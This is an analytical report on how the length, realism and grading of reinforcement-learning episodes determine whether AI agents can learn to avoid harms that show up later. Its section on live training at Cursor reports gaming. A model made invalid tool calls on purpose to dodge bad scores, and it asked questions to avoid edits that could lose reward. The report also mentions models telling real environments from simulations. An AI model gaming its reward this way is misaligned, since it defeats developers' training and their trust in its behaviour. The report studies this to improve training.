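# Will longer training episodes teach AI agents to avoid delayed harms?

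## What is a training episode, and when is a harm outside it?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to train agents, which are language models that take many steps, such as running commands, editing files and clicking through websites, without a person directing each one. The score can reflect only what has happened by the time of scoring. Some mistakes cause harm only later, and some harm people whom the training set-up leaves out. Whether longer and more realistic training would help depends on how an attempt begins, how it ends and what goes into its score.

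### How an agent learns from scored attempts

In an early-2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build training material for them. They describe a task as a prompt and a grader. The environment is the set of actions the model can take, plus whatever determines the effects of those actions, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. In one of their examples, the agent has to fix a bug in a code repository with a failing test suite, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a clone of Airbnb. The grader, which can be a set of tests, a program, a second model acting as judge, or a person, outputs the reward.

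An episode is one bounded attempt at a task or sequence of tasks, after which the agent gets a score used in training. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the typical setup, in which the agent acts turn by turn until it declares itself finished or reaches a turn limit, and a verifier then gives it a 1 or a 0. The model's recorded run through one episode is called a rollout.

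*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that does this at a large scale. In its longest tasks, the agent builds a whole software repository from a written specification, working inside a container (a sealed-off copy of a computer system). A separate model, the grader, writes its own tests and scores the code. For the smaller of the two models trained, a run lasted 1.93 hours on average. Such runs involve hundreds of interactions and about a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If the agent runs out of time, the grader scores whatever it has produced. Either way, the whole run gets a single reward, computed after it ends.

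A lone reward says little about whether the agent did better than it usually does, so the algorithm runs the same task several times and compares. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 answers to each question and gave each answer a group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

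A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a server so that a stalled job can run. The grader gives 1 if the job completes and 0 if it does not. Of 16 rollouts, eight fail, two succeed by finding and compressing old log files, and six succeed by deleting the server's backups, which is quicker. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every successful rollout has an advantage of +1 and every failed one has an advantage of −1. Training therefore reinforces each rollout that deletes backups as strongly as each one that compresses logs, and there are three times as many that delete backups.

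Now suppose we score the same sixteen rollouts with a grader that gives 0 to any rollout that destroyed the backups. Only the two that compressed logs score 1. The mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, which puts those two rollouts at roughly +2.65 and the other fourteen at −0.38.

Because the algorithm compares rollouts with one another, a penalty can teach the agent to avoid a harm only if at least one rollout avoids it. Barber and Denain note that when every attempt at a task gets the same score, the algorithm has no signal about which approach works better. If all 16 rollouts had deleted the backups, and the grader had subtracted the same penalty from each score, the penalty would have cancelled out.

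Another issue is credit assignment, the problem of working out which of an episode's many actions earned or lost the reward. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, the parts of a run that go into training all get the advantage of the whole run, so a deletion in the middle of a two-hour success gets the same credit as the harmless commands before and after it.

### How far ahead training applies pressure

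In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time after a model acts over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. Anything later cannot have influenced an update to the model's weights. In his example, training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. No update could have responded to a consequence that came more than six months after the action that caused it, so the incentivized episode can last six months at most, and it may well be much shorter.

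Developers use the word "episode" more casually. Carlsmith's "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, after which they give a reward. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, defines an episode in roughly this way, as one complete attempt from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. The casual and stricter meanings often coincide, largely because the system resets the environment to a clean starting state between tasks, so nothing the agent did in one attempt can affect its score in the next. A persistent environment, which keeps its state between tasks, removes that guarantee.

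Training can push an agent to consider rewards beyond what its developers call an episode. Carlsmith gives an example in which an agent can, each day, take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. He cites 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the group comparison above, learned to take the point. Q-learning, a different algorithm, sometimes settled on giving almost 90% of the time, although its designers had set it up to ignore reward from later episodes. Carlsmith recommends examining the details of the algorithm and running experiments to find out how far ahead the training pressure extends.

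A harm beyond the incentivized episode can still matter to the agent for other reasons. Carlsmith notes that a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could end up with the goal of collecting them over all time, since both goals may earn the same reward. Similarly, an agent might look after backups even though no reward ever depended on them, perhaps because its earlier training on human writing included plenty of advice to keep backups. In the disk-space example, however, the updates favoured deletion, because deleting the backups had a benefit inside the episode and did harm only outside it.

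Carlsmith leaves one important case out of his definition. A supervisor who predicts consequences well could reward an action today for what it will probably cause next month, so the update would depend on the future without anyone waiting for it. He also mentions slower "outer loops" of selection, such as researchers trying several training methods and keeping the one that works best. A company does something similar when it rewrites a grader after a customer complains. Carlsmith expects most such loops to be weak compared with the direct updates.

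### Three conditions for a harm to lower the reward

Carlsmith's definition is about time. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's text suggested thinking instead of everything that lies on a causal path from the agent's action to its reward, and observed that these things occupy a region of space as well as time. With the grader added, a harm has to meet three conditions before it can lower the reward:

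1. It happens before the grader scores the rollout.
2. It happens inside the environment.
3. The grader counts it.

In the earlier example of the deleted backups, the agent removes them twenty minutes into a two-hour rollout. On a real server, a disk fails three weeks later and a company discovers it has lost its invoices.

The harm comes far too late to affect the reward, which was final after two hours. Waiting for it would slow training greatly. Wang and colleagues trained their larger model for 48 steps in about 75 hours. If each step had to wait three weeks for its rollouts and could not start before the previous one finished, those steps would take more than two and a half years. A simulated server avoids this wait because its designer can move the clock forward three weeks in a moment.

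A longer episode deals with the timing but doesn't change what the environment contains. For the loss to occur in the simulation, the simulated disk has to fail and somebody has to need the files. A container with a file system and a stalled job doesn't include an accountant who would need them. The designers could add one, but they would probably do so only if they had already thought of the backups as something an agent might damage. The simulation is even less likely to include the company's customers, who may now have to prove what they paid. Harm to them is an off-environment cost, meaning that it falls on people or systems that the training environment does not contain, however long the episode runs.

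Even if the designers manage all of this, and both the disk and the restore fail before scoring, a grader that checks only whether the job completed still gives a 1. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a verifier judges whether the final state of the environment or the whole record of the run satisfies the task instruction under a given rubric. An instruction to free disk space may not mention backups. The whole record includes the delete command, but the command affects the score only if the rubric covers it.

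The grader can also make up for the other two failures. The loss takes three weeks to show, but the deletion can be detected at minute twenty. A rubric line requiring intact backups would therefore penalise it in an ordinary two-hour episode with no accountant and no failing disk. That line is a stand-in measure, scored now because it predicts a later consequence. It works because people already know that companies without backups risk losing their data. Harms that nobody thought to write down are harder to penalise, because the actual consequence has to occur in time to be scored. Even then, it may have little effect on training, for instance where the algorithm discounts later rewards.

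### Four meanings of "long"

Claims that agents now train or work on "long" tasks can refer to at least four quantities. The best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. METR says this measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

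Wall-clock time is how long the agent runs, like the 1.93 hours in Alibaba's training. Another measure is the number of steps. The term "horizon" can be confusing because Chen and colleagues use it for the number of decisions or actions a task requires, while METR measures it in human hours.

Simulated time is the time that passes inside the environment. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a test rather than a training environment, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to The Decoder, one run takes about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours of real time. Epoch AI says that in the second version, the agent runs the business for a simulated year, deals with adversarial suppliers and customers who demand refunds, and is scored on the money it has at the end. If an agent were trained in an environment like this, a bad deal in March could lower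 its reward by reducing its balance in December. The harm to a customer who got a bad product but never asked for a refund would not affect the reward.

For delayed harm, it is useful to compare the harm horizon, meaning the time from an action until its harm shows, with the time that passes during the episode in the world where the harm would occur. On a real server, that is wall-clock time. A rise in METR's figure does not by itself give harms longer to appear, because an agent that finishes eight hours of human work in two hours leaves two hours for something to go wrong, and a faster agent leaves less. An episode can also be long without a rise in METR's figure. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, but an agent that worked through them without a break would have a very long episode, both by the clock and in steps. Many short tasks in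 a persistent environment could therefore expose an agent to delayed consequences that no single task would.

### Absorbed or outrun?

One might expect longer and more realistic training to bring most harms inside the episode. Training has moved quickly in that direction. In September 2025, Guo and colleagues explained that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, because slow evaluation held up training. A year later, Wang and colleagues were training on software projects with rollouts of about two hours. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were starting to include the project trackers and editors that engineers use. If such an environment also persists from task to task, an agent that deletes the backups in one task may lose reward in a later task that requires them.

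The opposite view is that many harms will continue to fall outside training episodes, even as episodes get longer. More capable agents get bigger jobs, and mistakes in those jobs may surface later and affect people further from the work. If a loss takes three weeks to appear, extending an episode from two hours to twenty won't capture it. On this view, training mostly addresses quick, local harms that developers would have noticed anyway, and the harms it misses grow as companies give agents more consequential work.

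## How long and how realistic are agents' training episodes in 2026?

Published accounts from 2026 describe training episodes that last several hours. That is long enough to include a problem that appears the same afternoon, such as a build that breaks because a file is missing, but not a disk failure three weeks later. Developers are also trying to make episodes more realistic by using simulated clocks, chains of related tasks and real customers' work.

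### Episodes of several hours

In the repository-building runs at Alibaba, Wang and colleagues gave each task 16 rollouts. The slowest rollout took four hours or more in 9.5% of tasks for the smaller model and 61.1% for the flagship, Qwen 3.8. The flagship's score on NL2RepoBench, a repository-building benchmark, rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps. Training on multi-hour episodes therefore works. We can't tell how much the length contributed, because nobody trained the same model on shorter episodes for comparison.

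A few hours can be long enough for a delayed problem to surface within the same episode. In one of their recorded runs, the agent was building a Python library of nine packages and had handed parts of the work to sub-agents, one of which stopped partway through. The agent's own tests later all passed, but an import check then found that several packages were missing, and the agent started another attempt at them.

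In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers by reading each paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours. They considered it infeasible to train on whole attempts, so they limited episodes to two hours, then four, then six. The agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark for this task, rose from 55.9 before reinforcement learning to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages. The agent had also had more training by the later stages, so the longer limits may not explain the whole gain. Even before the first stage, its runs on the benchmark averaged 8.9 hours, longer than any episode in its reinforcement learning.

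Other developers give less detail. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes training its coding model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The report mentions hundreds of tool calls on long tasks but doesn't give episode length in hours. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says training episodes for the next version can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, but it doesn't give a duration either. Tokens don't convert neatly into hours, because an agent may write a short command and then wait a long time for a program to finish.

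### What makes long episodes expensive

Each training step in Wang and colleagues' repository-building runs uses 32 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in total. The algorithm compares the rewards of a task's 16 rollouts, so it can't learn from any of them until the slowest one finishes. For the smaller model, the slowest of each 16 took 2.96 hours on average, about an hour longer than the average rollout.

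Expensive graphics processors (GPUs) sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish. GPUs are needed both to generate rollouts and to update the model. If one pool alternates between the two jobs, GPUs that finish their rollouts early have to wait for the rest. If each job has its own pool, the training pool often has no rollouts to train on. With the flagship model, 48 steps took 91 hours with a shared pool and 135 hours with separate pools. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 75 hours by moving groups of GPUs between the jobs as demand changed. Their scheduling doesn't change which consequences count in training, because every rollout still has the same time limit.

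A system can also keep its processors busy by starting new rollouts before it has finished learning from the old ones, but the data then comes from an outdated version of the model. Reinforcement learning works best on the current model's own attempts, because the update is meant to change what that model tends to do. Wang and colleagues compared systems whose data was on average 1 or 1.5 training steps old.

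There is a limit to how long any system can usefully wait for a consequence, because the model keeps changing as training continues. The flagship's training steps took about 1.6 hours each. A developer could in principle set a rollout aside for three weeks to see whether a disk fails and carry on training, but the model would have trained for about 320 more steps by the time the result came in.

Two workarounds let long rollouts continue despite this. Cursor loads new weights into the model during a rollout, so at least the later part comes from a recent version. Liu and colleagues carry unfinished rollouts over into the next round of training. In both cases, late consequences can still lower the reward, but the penalty may change a newer version of the model than the one that made the mistake.

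### Cutting episodes short

Most of the other workarounds shorten or skip part of the episode, which tends to remove late consequences. The simplest is a time limit. When all rollouts start together with the same limit, most also end together. In KLong, this overloaded the judge model and left other machines idle.

A limit also means the grader has to score unfinished work. If every unfinished rollout got a zero, an agent that was nearly done would score the same as one that had barely started. Wang and colleagues avoid this with partial scoring, which applied to about 6% of the smaller model's rollouts. But anything that would have gone wrong after the cut-off has no effect on the score. For example, if an agent reproducing a paper deletes its raw data in hour five and would need it again in hour eight, the deletion doesn't lower its score under a six-hour limit.

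Rollouts also have an overall time budget, which includes grading. If no valid reward arrives before it runs out, the system discards the rollout. This was rare for the smaller model, at 0.87% of rollouts. For the flagship, the slowest rollout was discarded for this reason in 38.2% of the tasks with complete timing records. The rollouts that gave consequences the most time to appear were therefore the most likely to be dropped from training.

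Some methods avoid running every attempt from start to finish. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that records the state of the environment and the agent's context after each turn. The system can return to any of these points and try a different continuation, and a verifier guides the choice of where to resume. That choice can affect whether the agent learns to avoid a delayed harm. If the agent deleted the backups in turn 40 and the system resumes from turn 60, every new continuation starts without backups, so comparing them can't teach the agent to keep the backups. If the system resumes from turn 39, some continuations may keep the backups and do better as a result.

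*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting the final reward of a coding run from its early part. The method writes a scoring rubric for the current task and stage, using experience from related past tasks. In training, it scored 1.9 percentage points higher than a baseline that used full rollouts, with 52.7% fewer tokens. A harm that would have appeared late in the run can affect the predicted reward without occurring, but only if the predictor recognises its early signs. It is unlikely to do so if no earlier run lasted long enough for the harm to show.

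Cursor discourages long episodes by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty grows fastest at the start, so that the model deals quickly with easy requests. An agent that runs three extra commands to check that a backup works loses reward for all three, and gains none back unless the grader checks the backup.

A developer may also choose not to train on all of a long run. Agents hand work to sub-agents and replace their own history with summaries when it gets too long, so a single run splits into many pieces. Wang and colleagues train on at most five pieces per run and choose the main agent's pieces first. This cut the computing time for updates by about a quarter compared with using every piece, and training scores stayed about the same. However, if a sub-agent ran the command that did the damage, its piece may be left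 out, and the run's low score would then not be used to train the decision that caused it.

### Environments whose clock keeps running

In many agent benchmarks, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes a platform for building simulated environments in which time passes and events occur whether or not the agent acts. For example, a friend may reply to a message while the agent is busy with something else. If the agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario that would take hours in reality can finish in minutes.

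That may matter more for delayed harm than a longer time limit, provided that someone has scripted the harm. In the platform's simulated smartphone, however, the clock stops once the agent reports back and starts again with the user's next message. Harms often show only after the agent has declared a job finished, and such a harm could appear in this environment only if the scenario included another turn.

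*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the smartphone for a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios, with apps such as email, calendars, shopping and cabs. In one scenario, the agent has to ask each colleague the user is meeting that day who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The time the agent spends thinking normally counts. Under that condition, OpenAI's GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting completed none of the timed scenarios, but it completed 34.4% when the test ignored the time it spent generating text.

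The grader in Gaia2 checks every action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a contact, against a list of correct actions that people prepared in advance. The agent can read without penalty. Because the number of actions of each type has to match the list, an unrequested deletion should fail the scenario immediately, even if the simulated user would never have missed the file. The grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs.

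This strictness suits phone tasks, where annotators can list the right actions. It would be much harder to apply to building a repository, which an agent can do in many acceptable ways. Froger and colleagues designed the grader for both reinforcement learning and testing, but their experiments only evaluate existing models, so they don't show whether an agent trained in such an environment would take more care over later events.

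### Rollouts that chain several tasks

Another way to lengthen an episode is to put several tasks in it. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, trained a small model on rollouts of four tasks each, all in the same environment. After a task, the agent can rewrite a set of notes that it will see in the next one.

In their simplest environment, the agent has to cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into holes. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D, but doesn't know at first which letter stands for which direction. Each letter keeps the same direction in all four tasks, so an agent that works out the directions and writes them down finds the later tasks easier.

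The usual training method would reward each task separately. Here, the credit for a task also includes the rewards of the tasks that follow:

credit for task *i* = mean of the rewards for task *i* and every later task in the rollout

In a sequence of four tasks, the credit for the first task is the average of all four rewards. The algorithm compares this credit with the first task's credit in other rollouts of the same sequence. A failure in the fourth task can therefore reduce the credit for what the agent did in the first. The model's success rate on the fourth task rose from 28% to 76%, which shows that the method taught it to use its notes.

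However, little besides information carries over from task to task. The notes and the environment's hidden rules persist, but a careless move in the first task does not damage the environment for the second. The agent can make later tasks harder for itself by taking bad notes or failing to explore. For this kind of training to teach it to protect backups, the files it deleted in the first task would have to still be missing in the fourth.

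Developers don't usually run large-scale training with that kind of persistence. Liu and colleagues' system, for instance, supports more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time and destroys each one after a single use. An environment where damage persists has to stay with one rollout until the sequence ends, and its tasks have to run in order. Chen and colleagues also worked with games and simulations, including later experiments in which a larger model controlled simple physical systems or inferred equations from data. Real software projects would be slower and messier to train on.

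### Training on live use

Coding companies put a lot of effort into making simulated work look real. Wang and colleagues ran their agents inside Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, partly so that the model would train in the same set-up it would later work in. Cursor gives each rollout a virtual machine that can run a full development environment with a browser, and connects the machine to a copy of the servers behind Cursor's product. Federico Cassano says in an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the resemblance matters because the model can sometimes tell when the environment is fake.

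Cursor also sends all of a training environment's internet traffic through a filter, to limit effects on the outside world. As a result, most harm to outsiders can't happen in training, and so can't lower the reward. At most, the grader could penalise an attempt that the filter blocked.

Training on real use removes this barrier. Cursor first did so with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

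0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. (The actual reward is more complicated.) The user's verdict comes almost at once, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update. If an accepted suggestion contains a bug that appears a week later, it keeps its 0.75.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company releases a version of the model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the result on its own tests and releases the new version, all in about five hours. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit. In a comparison on live traffic, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in the user's code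 by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The post doesn't give the full reward or specify how long an edit had to stay to count.

Training on live use includes people whom a simulation leaves out, such as the user, whom Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part to model. But a harm lowers the reward only if it changes how the user responds, and for now that means within an hour or so. A user who undoes a bad edit can affect training, but the user's customers, who may lose data a month later, can't. Waiting for their complaints would again leave Cursor with outdated data. At one release every five hours, a complaint that arrives after three weeks could concern a model about 100 versions old.

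Cursor also found that the model exploited gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples with an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Other systems that discard problematic rollouts risk the same problem. An agent that could escape a low score by running past its overall time budget would have a similar incentive, although Wang and colleagues do not report seeing this.

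In another case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who want to get work done will not tolerate them. That seems right for problems that users can see, but users would not complain in time about code that works today and fails next year.

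Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents work in the background for hours before returning to the user. They also expect it to be more informative, since the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. In January 2026, Cursor was already experimenting with coding agents that ran for weeks. If training waited for the user's verdict on a run like that, the episode would last for weeks, and the model that learned from the verdict would be many versions newer than the one that did the work.

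## How much of a delayed harm does a longer episode capture?

A three-day episode will capture most harms that take a few hours to appear, but very few that take a month. The simple model below, created for this report, illustrates this numerically using assumed rather than measured delays.

### Harms that show before scoring

Suppose an agent works steadily through an episode of length *T*, so that a harmful action is equally likely at any moment. Each harmful action causes its harm after a delay, and *F*(*s*) is the chance that the delay is no longer than *s*. If the agent acts with *s* hours left before scoring, the harm has a chance *F*(*s*) of showing in time. Averaging that chance over the episode gives

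share in time = (1/*T*) × the integral of *F*(*s*) from 0 to *T*

The result depends on how the delays vary. A simple choice is the exponential distribution, in which a harm that hasn't shown yet always has the same chance of showing in the next hour. If the mean delay is *L*, then

share in time = 1 − (*L*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*L*))

For three episode lengths, the formula gives these shares:

| Mean delay | 2-hour episode | 8-hour episode | 72-hour episode |
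|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 hours | 12% | 37% | 89% |
| 1 week | 0.6% | 2.3% | 19% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

With a mean delay of eight hours, extending the episode from 8 hours to 72 raises the share of harm that occurs within the episode from 37% to 89%. With a mean delay of 30 days, the same extension raises the share from 0.6% to 4.8%. That is almost nine times as much, but more than 95% of the harm still occurs after the episode ends.

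An episode has to last about 1.6 times the mean delay to catch half of the harm, and ten times the mean delay to catch 90%. For a mean delay of 30 days, that means episodes of 48 and 300 days, which are practical only with a simulated clock. A simulated year would catch 92% of harms with a mean delay of 30 simulated days, as long as the simulation contained them.

How much an episode captures also depends on how the delays are distributed. The 4.8% consists entirely of harms that come within three days. If the disk in the earlier example always failed exactly three weeks after the agent deleted the backups, a 72-hour episode would capture none of the harm.

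An average delay can also combine mistakes with very different delays. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes take an hour on average to cause harm and the other half take 30 days. The overall mean is about 15 days, yet an eight-hour episode captures 44% of the harm, nearly all of it from the mistakes that cause harm quickly. Training could then make the agent much more careful about those mistakes while barely changing how it handles the slower ones.

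### The gap at the end of an episode

In a 72-hour episode with a mean delay of eight hours, a mistake in the first hour is almost certain to cause its harm before scoring. A mistake made with one hour left has a 12% chance of doing so. Across the last eight hours, 37% of mistakes cause their harm before scoring, the same share as in a separate eight-hour episode. A longer episode therefore adds early hours in which most harms are captured, but doesn't increase the share captured in the final hours.

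This gap is more serious if agents take their riskiest steps late. A coding agent may finish by merging its changes and deleting files it no longer needs. The model spreads harmful actions evenly over the episode, so it overstates the share of harm that the episode captures for such an agent. An agent that can tell how much time is left might also learn to be careful only in the earlier hours.

One remedy is to keep the environment running after the agent has stopped. If the agent works for eight hours and grading happens 16 hours later, even a mistake in the last minute has twice the mean delay to cause harm. The share of harms captured rises from 37% to 91%, slightly more than in the 72-hour episode, in a third of the time. The model also generates no tokens during the wait. The environment still needs events in those hours, such as a scheduled restore or a simulated customer placing an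 order. With a mean delay of 30 days, the extra 16 hours would raise the share only from 0.6% to 2.7%.

### From showing in time to lowering the reward

A harm that shows in time still has to happen inside the environment, and the grader has to count it. If each of these has a 50% chance, then for the 72-hour episode with an eight-hour mean delay

coverage = 89% × 50% × 50% ≈ 22%

The 50% figures are arbitrary, but they are useful for comparing possible improvements. With these figures, even an endless episode couldn't raise coverage above 25%. A developer who kept the eight-hour episode and raised both chances to 90% would get coverage of 37% × 90% × 90% ≈ 30%, more than they would get by making the episode nine times as long. If the mean delay were 30 days, however, the eight-hour episode's coverage would be below 0.5% even with the same improvements.

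Multiplying the share in time by a single pair of percentages treats quick and slow harms alike, which probably overstates how much long episodes capture. Designers tend to build in the failures they have seen, and people see quick failures first. The environment and the grader may therefore be most likely to leave out the slow harms that a longer episode adds.

### Finding the action responsible

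Even when the penalty arrives before the episode ends, the training algorithm has to connect the low score with one command among hundreds. For example, the agent might delete the backups in hour 10, but the score drops only when a later job needs them in hour 60.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) estimates that agents working on software bugs take 20 to more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. If the run gets a single score, all those turns and tokens receive equal credit or blame.

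The algorithm can still find the action that caused the harm by comparing many rollouts. Harmless commands appear in both good and bad rollouts, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel out. The deletion appears more often in bad rollouts, so on balance training makes it less likely.

The number of rollouts needed to detect a delayed harm depends on how much else affects the score. Suppose an agent completes its task about half the time, and deleting the backups lowers its chance of success by 10 percentage points. If eight rollouts in a group of 16 delete the backups, the difference in success rate between the two halves has a standard error of about 25 points, more than twice the real effect. Cutting the standard error to 5 points would take about 400 rollouts. A deletion that always ruined the task would be much easier to detect.

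Long delays make the effect smaller because most of the harm appears after the episode ends. If a deletion's harm takes 30 days on average to appear, a 72-hour episode captures it in 4.8% of cases. Even if the task fails every time the harm appears, the success rate drops by only about 2.4 points. Detecting that drop with the same confidence would take about 7,000 three-day rollouts. For comparison, Alibaba's 48 training steps on its flagship model used about 25,000 rollouts of a few hours each, spread over many different tasks.

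### Why the noise grows with length

The update to the model has its own source of noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a basic form of the update, in which the algorithm multiplies the final reward by a sum with one term for each token. Each term points in the direction that would make its token more likely. The terms vary randomly, so the variance of their sum grows as the run gets longer. In the paper's experiments, models often improved for hundreds of training steps before the updates suddenly became very large and the scores collapsed.

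Researchers disagree about how fast the noise grows. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives roughly linear growth with the number of turns, under stated assumptions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, argue that it can grow exponentially. After a correct early action, a run may still fail because of a later mistake, so the same action gets different final scores in different rollouts. Zhang warns against any rule based on length alone, because the variance also depends on the task and on what the algorithm compares each score with.

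That comparison gets worse over long runs. As Jiang and colleagues explain, the group method compares every action in a run with the same average, which reflects the chance of success at the start. But the agent's chance of finding the right answer rises sharply after a successful search and falls sharply after a failed one. An action taken from a bad position can therefore look like a mistake even if it was the best one available. In the backup example, everything the agent did between hour 10 and hour 60 would look worse than it was.

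To separate the effect of length from other sources of difficulty, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that shared the same decision rules and reasoning and differed only in how many actions they required. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable.

The noise can also make updates conflict. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. At the worst point, more than 40% of the updates for the same action in the same situation conflicted.

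Better algorithms reduce the problem. Li and colleagues adjust the baseline each token is compared against according to how much noise has built up. Their method matched the performance of groups of 32 rollouts using groups of four, which cut the number of tokens by more than 65%. They tested it on reasoning problems, some with tools, which are much shorter than a multi-hour episode.

### Testing one action at a time

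The most direct way to measure an action's effect is to go back and try an alternative. Zhang shows that the average difference in reward between a run with the action and a run with the alternative is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided both runs start from exactly the same state before the action and continue under the same conditions. For the deleted backups, this means restoring the server to hour 10 and running the remaining 62 hours with the backups in place.

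Doing this for every action in a 200-action episode would take 200 extra runs, each about half an episode long on average, for a total of about 100 times the original running time. The system would have to choose a few actions to test, and it could easily leave out a deletion that looked harmless at the time.

Training also has to include examples of keeping the backups, which an agent that always deletes them may never produce in its own retries. *SERO* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restores a state that the agent reached and has an expert program continue from there, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. This could teach an agent to keep backups, provided that the expert keeps them and, as with SPROUT, the system resumes from before the deletion.

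### Credit over several timescales

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use a cheaper method that combines three signals. The long-term signal is the outcome of the task. The short-term signal is +1 if the environment's reply shows that an action worked, −1 if it shows that the action failed, and 0 otherwise. The medium-term signal is negative if the last few actions all failed, or if none of them made progress. The method uses the two faster signals to adjust the credit from the outcome:

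weight = 1 + λ × (α × short-term signal + β × medium-term signal)

credit for the action = weight × discounted future reward

The settings λ, α and β control the strength of the adjustment, and the method keeps the weight within fixed limits. On ALFWorld, a small model trained this way scored 95.3, compared with 92.0 without the adjustment. Removing either signal lowered the score to about 91.

The faster signals could reward actions that cause delayed harm. Deleting the backups immediately frees disk space, so the short-term signal would probably be positive. If the episode ended before anyone needed the backups, the deletion would get more credit than without the method.

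Only the long-term signal includes the delayed harm, and discounting can make the harm's weight in that signal very small. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a penalty that arrives 50 steps after the action has about 8% of its original weight. Huo and colleagues limited episodes to 50 steps on ALFWorld and 30 on a simulated shopping site, so their results provide little evidence about harms that arrive hundreds of steps later.

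### Fewer scores for the same budget

If a rollout's compute is proportional to its length, the compute for 900 eight-hour rollouts is enough for only 100 rollouts of 72 hours. The agent works for the same total time in both cases. With a mean delay of eight hours, the longer rollouts capture about 2.4 times as much harm, but each score covers nine times as many actions.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord measures this inefficiency in bits. A pass/fail score gives a model at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. Ord estimates that an agent might generate a million tokens on a task that takes a person about an hour and a half, so the score would provide less than one bit per million tokens. Learning to predict the next word of a text provides about three bits per token, even late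 in training.

A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit, and it provides that much only when the model succeeds half the time. The same formula applies to a grader that reports only whether a particular harm occurred. If the harm occurs in 1% of rollouts, the grade provides 0.08 bits on average.

Ord recognises that these figures are upper limits on information and don't measure how much a model learns. Graders can also give partial credit, as Alibaba's did, which allows more than one bit per episode. Some information is far more useful than the rest.

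*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation for why reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, even though it provides few bits of information. Those bits all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to the task. Reinforcement learning therefore works well when the model needs only a small change from what it already knows.

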